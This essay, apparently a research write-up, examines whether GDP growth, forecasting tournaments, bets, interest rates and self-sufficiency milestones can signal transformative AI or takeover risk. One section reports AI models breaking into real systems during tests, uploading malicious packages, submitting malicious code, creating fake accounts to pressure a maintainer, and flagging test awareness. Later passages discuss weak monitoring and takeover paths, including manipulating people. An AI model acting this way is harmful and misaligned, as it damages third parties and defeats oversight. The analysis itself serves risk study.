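Much of the recent US economic growth came from building AI infrastructure. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives the first estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, and software spending at 9.6%. Housing investment fell by 3.3%, partly because data centres displaced home building.

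The 37.4% greatly overstates the gain to American output, because foreign factories make much of the equipment. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas adds the same amount to American investment and to American imports, which GDP subtracts, so it adds nothing to GDP. If firms haven't installed the chip yet, it counts as stock instead, and the purchase should still cancel out unless statisticians record the two sides at different times. Zahn's claim in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* that AI probably pushed the first GDP estimate down, because technology firms had imported so many semiconductors, therefore isn't quite right.

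The national accounts have no line for AI, so any estimate of the boom's net contribution to growth is rough. Hindustan Times reports that data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the pace a year earlier. The increase of about $50 billion is 0.15% of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. Software is about 2% of the economy, so growth of 9.6% adds about 0.2 percentage points, though not all of that software is related to AI. If annual spending on AI hardware rose by $200 billion and three-quarters of the money went abroad, the hardware would add 0.15 points to growth after subtracting imports, compared with 0.6 points before.

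On these figures, the boom contributes about half a percentage point of the 2.3% growth. The hardware numbers are guesses. If American factories had made all the equipment, its contribution would be nearly one percentage point.

The effect of using AI is probably smaller so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for 1.4% of American work in mid-2026. Even if AI had doubled productivity on that work, output would be only about 0.7% higher, and the gain would have built up over several years. AI can therefore make an economy look stronger before its use has added much to output.

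Growth from building also stops easily, because spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre construction stayed at $105 billion for another year, it would add nothing to growth, and if it fell by half, it would subtract about as much as it added last year. The IMF describes a scenario in which disappointment with AI leads firms to cut investment and US shares fall by 20%. According to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), world growth would then be 1.1% lower than in the main forecast by 2028.

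Share prices affect consumers too. The Standard attributes most of the growth in American consumer spending to richer households, whose wealth had risen with the stock market before AI shares fell in the autumn. If households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. The crash would not immediately change how capable or dangerous AI systems are.

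US spending on imported chips adds to growth in the countries that make them rather than in the United States. Mint reports that the IMF forecasts 10.7% growth for Taiwan in 2026, a rate that would double output in less than seven years. Most of this must reflect foreign demand for Taiwanese chips, since firms in Taiwan have the same AI models as everyone else. Taiwan's growth would therefore be a misleading early sign of an AI transformation. Imports and exports cancel for the world as a whole, so a building boom counts in full towards gross world product (GWP).

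The IMF doesn't expect AI to change growth dramatically in the next few years. In its optimistic scenario, AI investment pays off sooner and productivity rises faster, yet world GDP is only 0.6% higher by 2029, according to 央广网's news report *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the boom will deliver faster productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

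### The computer precedent

An economist in the late 1980s could have said the same about computers. When Solow remarked in 1987 that they were missing from the productivity statistics, American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since 1973. That rate held until 1995, then rose to nearly 3% until about 2004, before falling again. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology, including both the use of computers and better methods of making them.

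If AI followed the same schedule from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as computers did from Solow's remark, the productivity revival would begin around the end of 2030. That schedule assumes a lag of eight years, but the lag for computers was longer if counted from the IBM PC's release in 1981, and about forty years if counted from the 1950s, when firms were already buying large computers. Christiano's point about short development cycles suggests that the lag for AI could be shorter.

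Even a full repeat of the computer-driven productivity revival would not meet the growth definitions of transformative AI. That revival added at most about one and a half percentage points to productivity growth for a decade. Meeting Barnett's threshold would take an effect almost twenty times as large.

In Brynjolfsson's J-curve, the delay comes from uncounted investment in reorganisation. The resulting error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast that investment is changing. If firms shifted an extra 0.5% of working time into reorganisation every year for four years, measured growth would be about half a point too low in each of those years, so a reported 2.1% would really be 2.6%. The error would disappear once the share of time spent on reorganisation stopped rising, and the statistics would overstate growth when that share fell. This could be happening now, but the official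 figures would look the same if AI had done little, so they can't confirm Brynjolfsson's account until the gains arrive.

Estimates of AI's current effect on productivity growth vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's range of 0.5 to 1.3 points. An effect of 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the statistics, while one of 1.3 points should soon be noticeable. Cunningham objects that both estimates effectively assume AI will not improve, an assumption that AI progress in 2025 and 2026 clearly contradicted.

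Computers caused harm before the productivity revival. In November 1988, the year after Solow's remark and seven years before the revival, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The worm is no precedent for a loss of control, because it did limited damage and administrators cleaned it up within days. But it could spread without firms changing how they worked.

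AI's abilities improved greatly in 2025 and 2026, while economic growth stayed well within its historical range. This rules out the view that growth follows abilities within a year or two, but it is much weaker evidence about longer lags. If the lag is five years, the abilities of 2026 will affect output in 2031, and even someone who expects explosive growth should expect normal growth today. Kokotajlo, Barnett and the economists who expect modest effects could all have predicted the growth seen so far.

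### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models entered real organisations' computer systems during tests meant to be harmless. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

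In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour in these incidents misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

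In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it says that no harm resulted. When its researchers later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour outside tests has improved.

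These incidents are poor evidence of how often models would attack on their own, because people's mistakes played a large part in them. They are better evidence of what models can do, because the targets were real. None of the incidents required the model to be profitable, widely used, or connected to anything that affects GDP.

Anthropic's disclosures and the British test happened to fall in the same quarter as the fastest American growth in three years, so a plot of incidents against GDP would show both rising together. Consumer spending makes up more than two-thirds of the economy and grew at 4.2%, contributing almost 3 of that quarter's 4.3 percentage points of growth. It has no plausible connection to the break-ins.

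The incidents fit one of the conditions Kokotajlo listed for a slow takeoff, which is that people can learn from smaller failures before the point of no return. They happened while the economy was growing by 2.3% a year, so this kind of warning can come without a four-year doubling of output. Nobody has observed either the point of no return or an acceleration in growth, so it is untested which will come first.

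### Assessments of speed and risk

In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

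This kind of reassurance lasts only until the models' abilities improve. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and checkable results, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At the new pace, progress that used to take a year would take six months, so a judgment about the models of July 2026 could be out of date by early 2027, before annual GDP for 2026 is available.

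By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in October that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains.

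METR and Google DeepMind could both be right, since they studied different companies and AI may speed up well-specified tasks before it affects a broad index. Faster research at one company would matter for risk even if the others saw no speedup. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, unless the help from AI increased sharply within weeks or he meant something looser than a measurable acceleration. Automated AI research is also a possible forecasting target, but forecasters would need a more exact definition of it than either statement gives.

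Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter because the companies hold the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the speed-up, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers accelerate. METR also inferred from examples withheld from the public version of the risk report that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. GDP may be the wrong measure to watch for danger, but anyone can check it, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the sources of its revisions. Its third estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is due on December 23.

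Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold can be met by a speed-up that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models. The announcement has an exact date, as a good resolution criterion should, but that date marks a change in the company's judgment.

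## Forecasting tournaments, expert surveys and bets

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about both explosive growth and AI catastrophe under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, organised the tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about near-term events, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

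FRI could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for its long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of others. This gives people a reason to think hard if they expect the others to do the same, but it compares forecasts only with other forecasts.

### Two targets in one tournament

The growth question asked whether world output would, in any year up to 2100, exceed 115% of its highest previous annual level. This is Barnett's rule with half the growth threshold. The growth medians below come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the extinction medians come from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page partly written by AI. In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

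| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| World output 15% above its earlier peak in some year | 2.75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median forecast was about nine times the superforecasters' for growth, six times for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. On these figures, the two groups disagreed about growth at least as much as about danger.

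But the 25% is the median of only five people. In a survey FRI ran after the tournament, which did not reward accuracy, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5% on the same growth question, against 3% for 78 superforecasters, so most of the gap between the two groups had disappeared.

That survey also had a question about the chance of transformative AI by 2070, which FRI defined as the same 15% rise in output. The AI experts' median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 3.8%, both higher than their answers for 2100. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so some respondents were inconsistent, probably because they reacted more to the words "transformative AI" than to the number. The main advantage of a growth target is its exactness, which is lost when forecasters answer this way.

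The superforecasters thought very capable AI was likely. They gave a median 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on superintelligence, would publicly affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Dividing their 2.75% for 15% growth by that 75% suggests they gave AGI less than a 4% chance of producing even one year of such growth. In the later survey, FRI defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has comparably profound effects. The superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, so their 3.8% for 15% growth implies a chance of about 29% once such AI exists. These ratios are rough because they combine medians from different questions. Still, the growth figure alone would make the superforecasters seem far more sceptical about AI than they were.

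### The forecasters' record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts, the AI experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% respectively to the scores that language models went on to reach, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

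This record is of limited help in deciding whom to believe about 2100. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so it gives no general reason to prefer either. The experts were more accurate on AI, which is a reason to trust them more about how fast its abilities will improve, but their views on how an economy or a government would respond have not yet been tested.

Discussion did not settle the matter either. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says the organisers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into agreed estimates, but this did not happen for most risks. Hadshar reports that during the tournament the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%.

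In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk, 11 on each side. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups studied each other's arguments at length, but neither moved much. They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement, but FRI expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

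The two sides were much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So much of their dispute about 2100 was over timing, with the sceptics expecting any disaster to come slowly. By Barnett's argument, the dates of slow disasters are the hardest to forecast.

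Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a similar deadlock over economic forecasts, even though everyone can look at the same statistics. Its author, who is sceptical of sudden change, suggests that the two camps may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started with.

### The 2026 survey of economic forecasts

In a March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues tested where the disagreement comes from by surveying academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated how likely each of three levels of AI ability was by 2030. They then forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming AI had reached a given level.

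In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, outperforms every paralegal and customer service agent, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

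An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios described abilities and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay their use. Each conditional forecast therefore separates what AI can do from how it is used in the economy, as Cotra's definition of transformative AI is meant to do.

The average economist gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Yet the median forecast in all five groups was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. Economists also expected that, in that scenario, 55% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050, down from 62%, and the richest tenth of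 households would own 80% of wealth.

At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in 20 years and ends up 21% larger than it would at the forecast 2.5%. That would be a large gain, but 3.5% is about the rate at which the United States grew after the Second World War. In a world where AI already does most things better than people, growth would still be far below Barnett's 30%.

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the experts' disagreement came from different views about how fast AI would improve, and how much came from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The second source accounted for more of the disagreement in the long-run forecasts. Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about AI.

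An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose growth is 2% unless AI reaches the rapid scenario. Two economists both give that scenario a 25% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.25% and 4%. Two others agree that rapid AI would bring growth of 3.5%, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their forecasts are 2.15% and 2.6%. The pair who disagree strongly about the chance of rapid AI therefore have much closer growth forecasts than the pair who agree on it.

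This is good evidence for the complaint Barnett's commenter made in 2022. A stranger's late growth timeline is more likely to reflect views about bottlenecks and consumer demand than doubts about AI. An economist who expects 3.5% growth even with AI that surpasses people has no median date for 30% growth, but could still think such AI would be extremely dangerous.

A weakness of this finding is that the rapid scenario includes both AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks and AI that is vastly better. Respondents who pictured different systems would give different growth forecasts, and the calculation would count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This would most affect respondents who expect an intelligence explosion soon after 2030. The survey also covered the economy rather than loss of control, so it doesn't show whether the same split would be cleaner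 for risk forecasts. The 2023 follow-up suggests that risk forecasts depend on beliefs about alignment and politics, but these, unlike beliefs about housing demand, are about the danger itself.

The survey also predates the mathematical proofs and break-ins of the summer and autumn of 2026, so respondents might now give the rapid scenario a higher chance. Their forecasts of what would happen in that scenario should have changed less, because news about AI's abilities has little bearing on them.

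### Betting on growth

In August 2026 some of the people in this dispute bet on whether US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, are on Moll's page. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. Moll bet $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen.

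Each dollar on the fast-growth side stands against four dollars on the other. If someone stakes *a* to win *b*, the break-even probability is

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 60/300, or 20%. MacAskill's side should expect to gain if the chance is higher, and Moll's side if it is lower.

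EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, reports different stakes, with Moll paying $80,000 or receiving $20,000. The odds and the break-even probability are the same. It also places the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. The August terms name neither, so they may have joined later.

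A bet gives only a limit on each side's belief. If MacAskill thinks the chance is 40% and Moll thinks it is 2%, MacAskill expects to gain $10,000 on average and Moll $9,000, so both would accept the odds. They would also accept them if their beliefs were 25% and 15%. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok, who likes to call a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote that he would side with Moll but that neither side was bluffing.

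The terms show that even an economic target is hard to define exactly. As in Barnett's definition, growth counts only from the previous peak, here the highest quarterly output per person recorded at least a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2021, US output was about 12% higher than a year before, because the pandemic had cut it sharply in the spring of 2020, but only a percent or two above its pre-pandemic level. Without the peak rule, a deeper slump followed by a full recovery would have passed 15% with no help from AI.

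The population figure includes only human beings, even if statisticians start counting AI systems as people. If output per person rises by between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bet depends on the third official estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't count. These details could matter in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15.4% over the year to 2030. If the population grew by 0.4% in that year, output per person would rise by 14.9%, and the fast-growth side would lose even though AI had put one worker in nine out of a job.

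Barnett has made similar bets about the whole world. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of one with Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use passes 130% of its previous peak by January 2043. The energy clause partly answers the worry about price indexes, because statisticians can add up energy use without prices. If Barnett wins, he receives the value at that time of $4,000 invested in an American share index fund in July 2023. If he loses, he pays the value of $1,000 invested in the same way. The break-even probability is again 20%. Tying the payment to shares keeps the prize valuable if growth makes everyone richer, since share prices would probably rise too.

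People who fear AI have reasons to avoid the growth side of these bets, whatever they think of the odds. If humans lost control to AI before growth rose, these bettors would not collect. If growth rose first, the money could be useful, and MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. But in Kokotajlo's order of events, the money would arrive after the point of no return. The 20% is therefore the break-even chance that growth reaches 15% and the winners can still use the money.

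### Betting on a takeover

A direct bet on an AI takeover has a worse problem, because the person who predicted it would be dead or powerless on winning. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has bet against both Barnett and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, includes a rule about death in his terms. Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* says the payment is void if either man dies, although someone else will still name a winner. Karnofsky also raised the possibility of misaligned AI systems producing huge amounts for their own purposes. Official world output might exclude this production if the systems belonged to no country, so even a growth statistic could miss an AI takeover of production.

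One solution is for the optimist to pay first, so that the pessimist can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky agreed to repay as $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

But this bet is also a loan, so the chance of doom it implies depends on the interest rate. Over 13 years, $100 at 2% interest after inflation grows to $129. Yudkowsky breaks even if his expected repayment is also $129, which requires a 35% chance of doom. At 5% interest, the $100 grows to $189, and the break-even chance falls to 6%. Someone short of cash might take the same bet while thinking doom very unlikely. The lender also has to trust the borrower for 13 years, which limits the size of such bets.

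Yudkowsky and Christiano have discussed another arrangement, a bet on whether four successive years of growth above 10% would come before the end of the world. The person betting against growth would win once the end looked close enough. The bet is about which event comes first, the question at the centre of Kokotajlo's argument. The loser would still have to agree that the end was close, and then pay quickly.

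### Interest rates

Financial markets offer a bet of this kind on a much larger scale. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates should rise before advanced AI arrives, whether its effects are very good or disastrous. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up.

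A standard equation in economics combines these effects. The interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the chance each year that everyone dies. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 15%, it would be 16%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 10% annual chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

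Actual rates have been far below those levels. The 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded about 1.5% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, and about 2.5% by late 2025. If the whole increase came from fear of extinction, investors would be allowing for an extra 1% risk each year, or 26% over the 30 years. If it came from expected growth, they would be expecting the economy to grow roughly one percentage point a year faster. Heavy government borrowing is a more ordinary explanation and may account for all of it. Most investors, then, seem to expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon.

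Chow, Halperin and Mazlish take market prices seriously because anyone who thinks investors are wrong can try to profit. When interest rates rise, the prices of existing bonds fall. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about half its value if its yield goes from 2.5% to 5%, so someone who had bet against it would gain a great deal. The gain comes when other investors change their minds, before any catastrophe, so this bet avoids some of the trouble with a bet on takeover itself, but it fails if investors don't see the takeover coming.

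The argument depends on investors who have thought about AI and have enough money to move the market. Some of them might save more, contrary to the equation, because they expect AI to eliminate their wages and want to own part of the economy first. That would lower interest rates even if they expected explosive growth. Few large investors would bet much on an outcome in which nobody could spend the profits. The low rates are decent evidence of investors' growth expectations but weaker evidence about loss of control, because the people who price bonds have little reason to study it.

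The main defect of interest rates for choosing a target is that expectations of rapid growth and of loss of control would both raise them. A yield of 10% would be a strong sign that something extraordinary was coming, but we couldn't tell from it whether investors expected to become richer or to die.

### Scoring a direct warning

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

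News reports can easily lose the details needed to score a forecast. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies Hubinger's estimate to extinction within the next decade, which would run to 2036, but the summary at the top applies it to this decade, which ends about six years earlier. Hinton's figure, as Semafor quotes it, has no deadline.

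Christiano's warnings are more careful. His September statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, estimates a 4% chance of loss of control within a year and 15% within three years, and describes how it might happen. He thought developers could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that algorithms might improve more in the six months after that than they had in nearly a decade.

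In his November lectures, he gave no single number for his "high risk" of a takeover within three years. According to Christiano and Wiblin, this was because no quantitative model exists and there are no similar past events to count. He did say the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that. If developers slow down, the 50% estimate can't be tested.

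The three-year forecast has a deadline and a definition, so it seems possible to score. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives takeover by the end of 2029 a 15% chance and another gives it 1%. If there is no takeover, their scores are 0.0225 and 0.0001, so the second person scores better. A reader who had trusted them equally should then give the second person a 54% chance of having had the better forecast, so that reader would learn very little from three years without a takeover.

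If there is an AI takeover, pessimistic forecasters would score much better than optimistic ones, but there may be no one left to calculate the scores. Every score that people see will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest risk. A forecaster who cared about their record would learn to give a risk of zero, which is the least useful answer for anyone trying to prevent a takeover.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this, but it rewards people for predicting what others think. Another method is to track how a forecast changes. If someone's estimate for a fixed deadline is as good as it could be, its changes should be unpredictable, because the estimate already accounts for any news the forecaster expects. An estimate that nearly always moves in the same direction is a sign of bias. This test requires a fixed deadline, but "within the next year" is a different period each time someone says it, so the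 rise in Christiano's estimate from 4% in September to something more like 10% in November is only roughly a change in one forecast.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score than forecasts of takeover. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives Erdil's estimate as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, although Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040. A reader who trusted both equally, and took Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, should put 71% of their trust in Kokotajlo if the explosion happens and 62% in Erdil if it doesn't.

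For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence, while Erdil predicted AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

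## Milestones between capability and takeover

Kokotajlo and Erdil could compare their probabilities for an intelligence explosion because they roughly agreed on what AI would be able to do after one. Nobody has an equally clear picture of the point at which an AI takeover becomes unstoppable. Some researchers therefore forecast milestones that they hope are easier to define than that point and more closely tied to takeover risk than GDP is. The main candidates are AI that could survive without people and AI that can do AI research without them.

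### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, people disagreed over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as artificial general intelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thought it didn't, but she found the term too vague to be worth much argument and proposed self-sufficiency as a more concrete milestone. AI is self-sufficient when AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

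AI systems would need a wide range of skills to sustain themselves and multiply. Robots would have to repair the power stations and the buildings that house the chips. The systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Later they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build more data centres. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran short and protect themselves against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

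The self-sufficiency milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run the power plants but people still ran them, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Unlike Cotra's older definition of transformative AI, this milestone includes the adoption lag. She accepts this because she expects the lag inside the AI industry to be a couple of years at most. The industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate its own work, and AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

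She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. On the ten-year forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries.

Cotra chose self-sufficient AI as a target because a misaligned AI trying to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone. Otherwise, it would shut down when the power failed. The chance that such an AI has killed everyone by a given date therefore can't exceed the chance that self-sufficient AI exists by then. Someone who gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years has to reject Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, or expect extinction to come some other way.

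The limit applies only to deliberate killing by an AI that plans well and aims to outlive its victims. A reckless system might not try to survive, or might misjudge what it needed to survive. A person could also use AI to make a pathogen.

Cotra considered forecasting something more direct, such as the date when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She decided against it mainly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover, which is close to Barnett's reason for forecasting growth. Her own target is also somewhat vague, because she expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AI could manage without them.

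She also warned that takeover could come before self-sufficiency. AI systems might firmly control the world while people still did essential physical work, or might manipulate and coerce people into building what the systems lacked, as the AI in *AI 2027* does. She therefore thought developers should put safety measures in place before AI becomes self-sufficient. For the near term, she uses the milestone to decide what to watch for, since an AI trying to seize power this year would probably be taking steps towards needing people less.

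### Robots, repairs and tacit knowledge

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee thought ten years was far too soon. His median was 50 years, and he gave less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that AI would never reach that point.

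Lee's intuition comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and had written that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. He thinks the reasons are mundane problems such as repairs, reliability and thin profit margins. Waymo's self-driving cars work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them to replace most taxis.

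Humanoid robots are further behind. They can dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them, because they lack the touch and fine control of a human hand. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots.

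Cotra replied that today's robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she asked whether forecasters could simply extrapolate once production was clearly doubling every year. If factories make 10,000 this year and output doubles annually, the total built after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which reaches about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after nearly 17. On this trend, Lee is right about how long his numbers would take, and Cotra's ten years is long enough only if about ten million robots would do, though she did speak of needing millions. The calculation ignores robots that wear out, and Lee doesn't accept that today's models are good enough to start counting from.

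Lee also expects production to keep depending on both machines and people. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid can, as long as someone brings it the parts. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and the same is true of work on every telephone pole and in every crawl space. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people to keep a mostly automated economy running, while Cotra thought thousands might eventually be enough.

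The remaining dispute was about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings stop which faults. Cotra expected companies to train AI on those jobs because automating them would be profitable, and expected AI to get better at learning by trial and error. She added that very capable AI might not need humanoids if it could direct people in laboratories to develop tiny machines that copied themselves like bacteria. Lee didn't rule this out, but he thought it might take decades.

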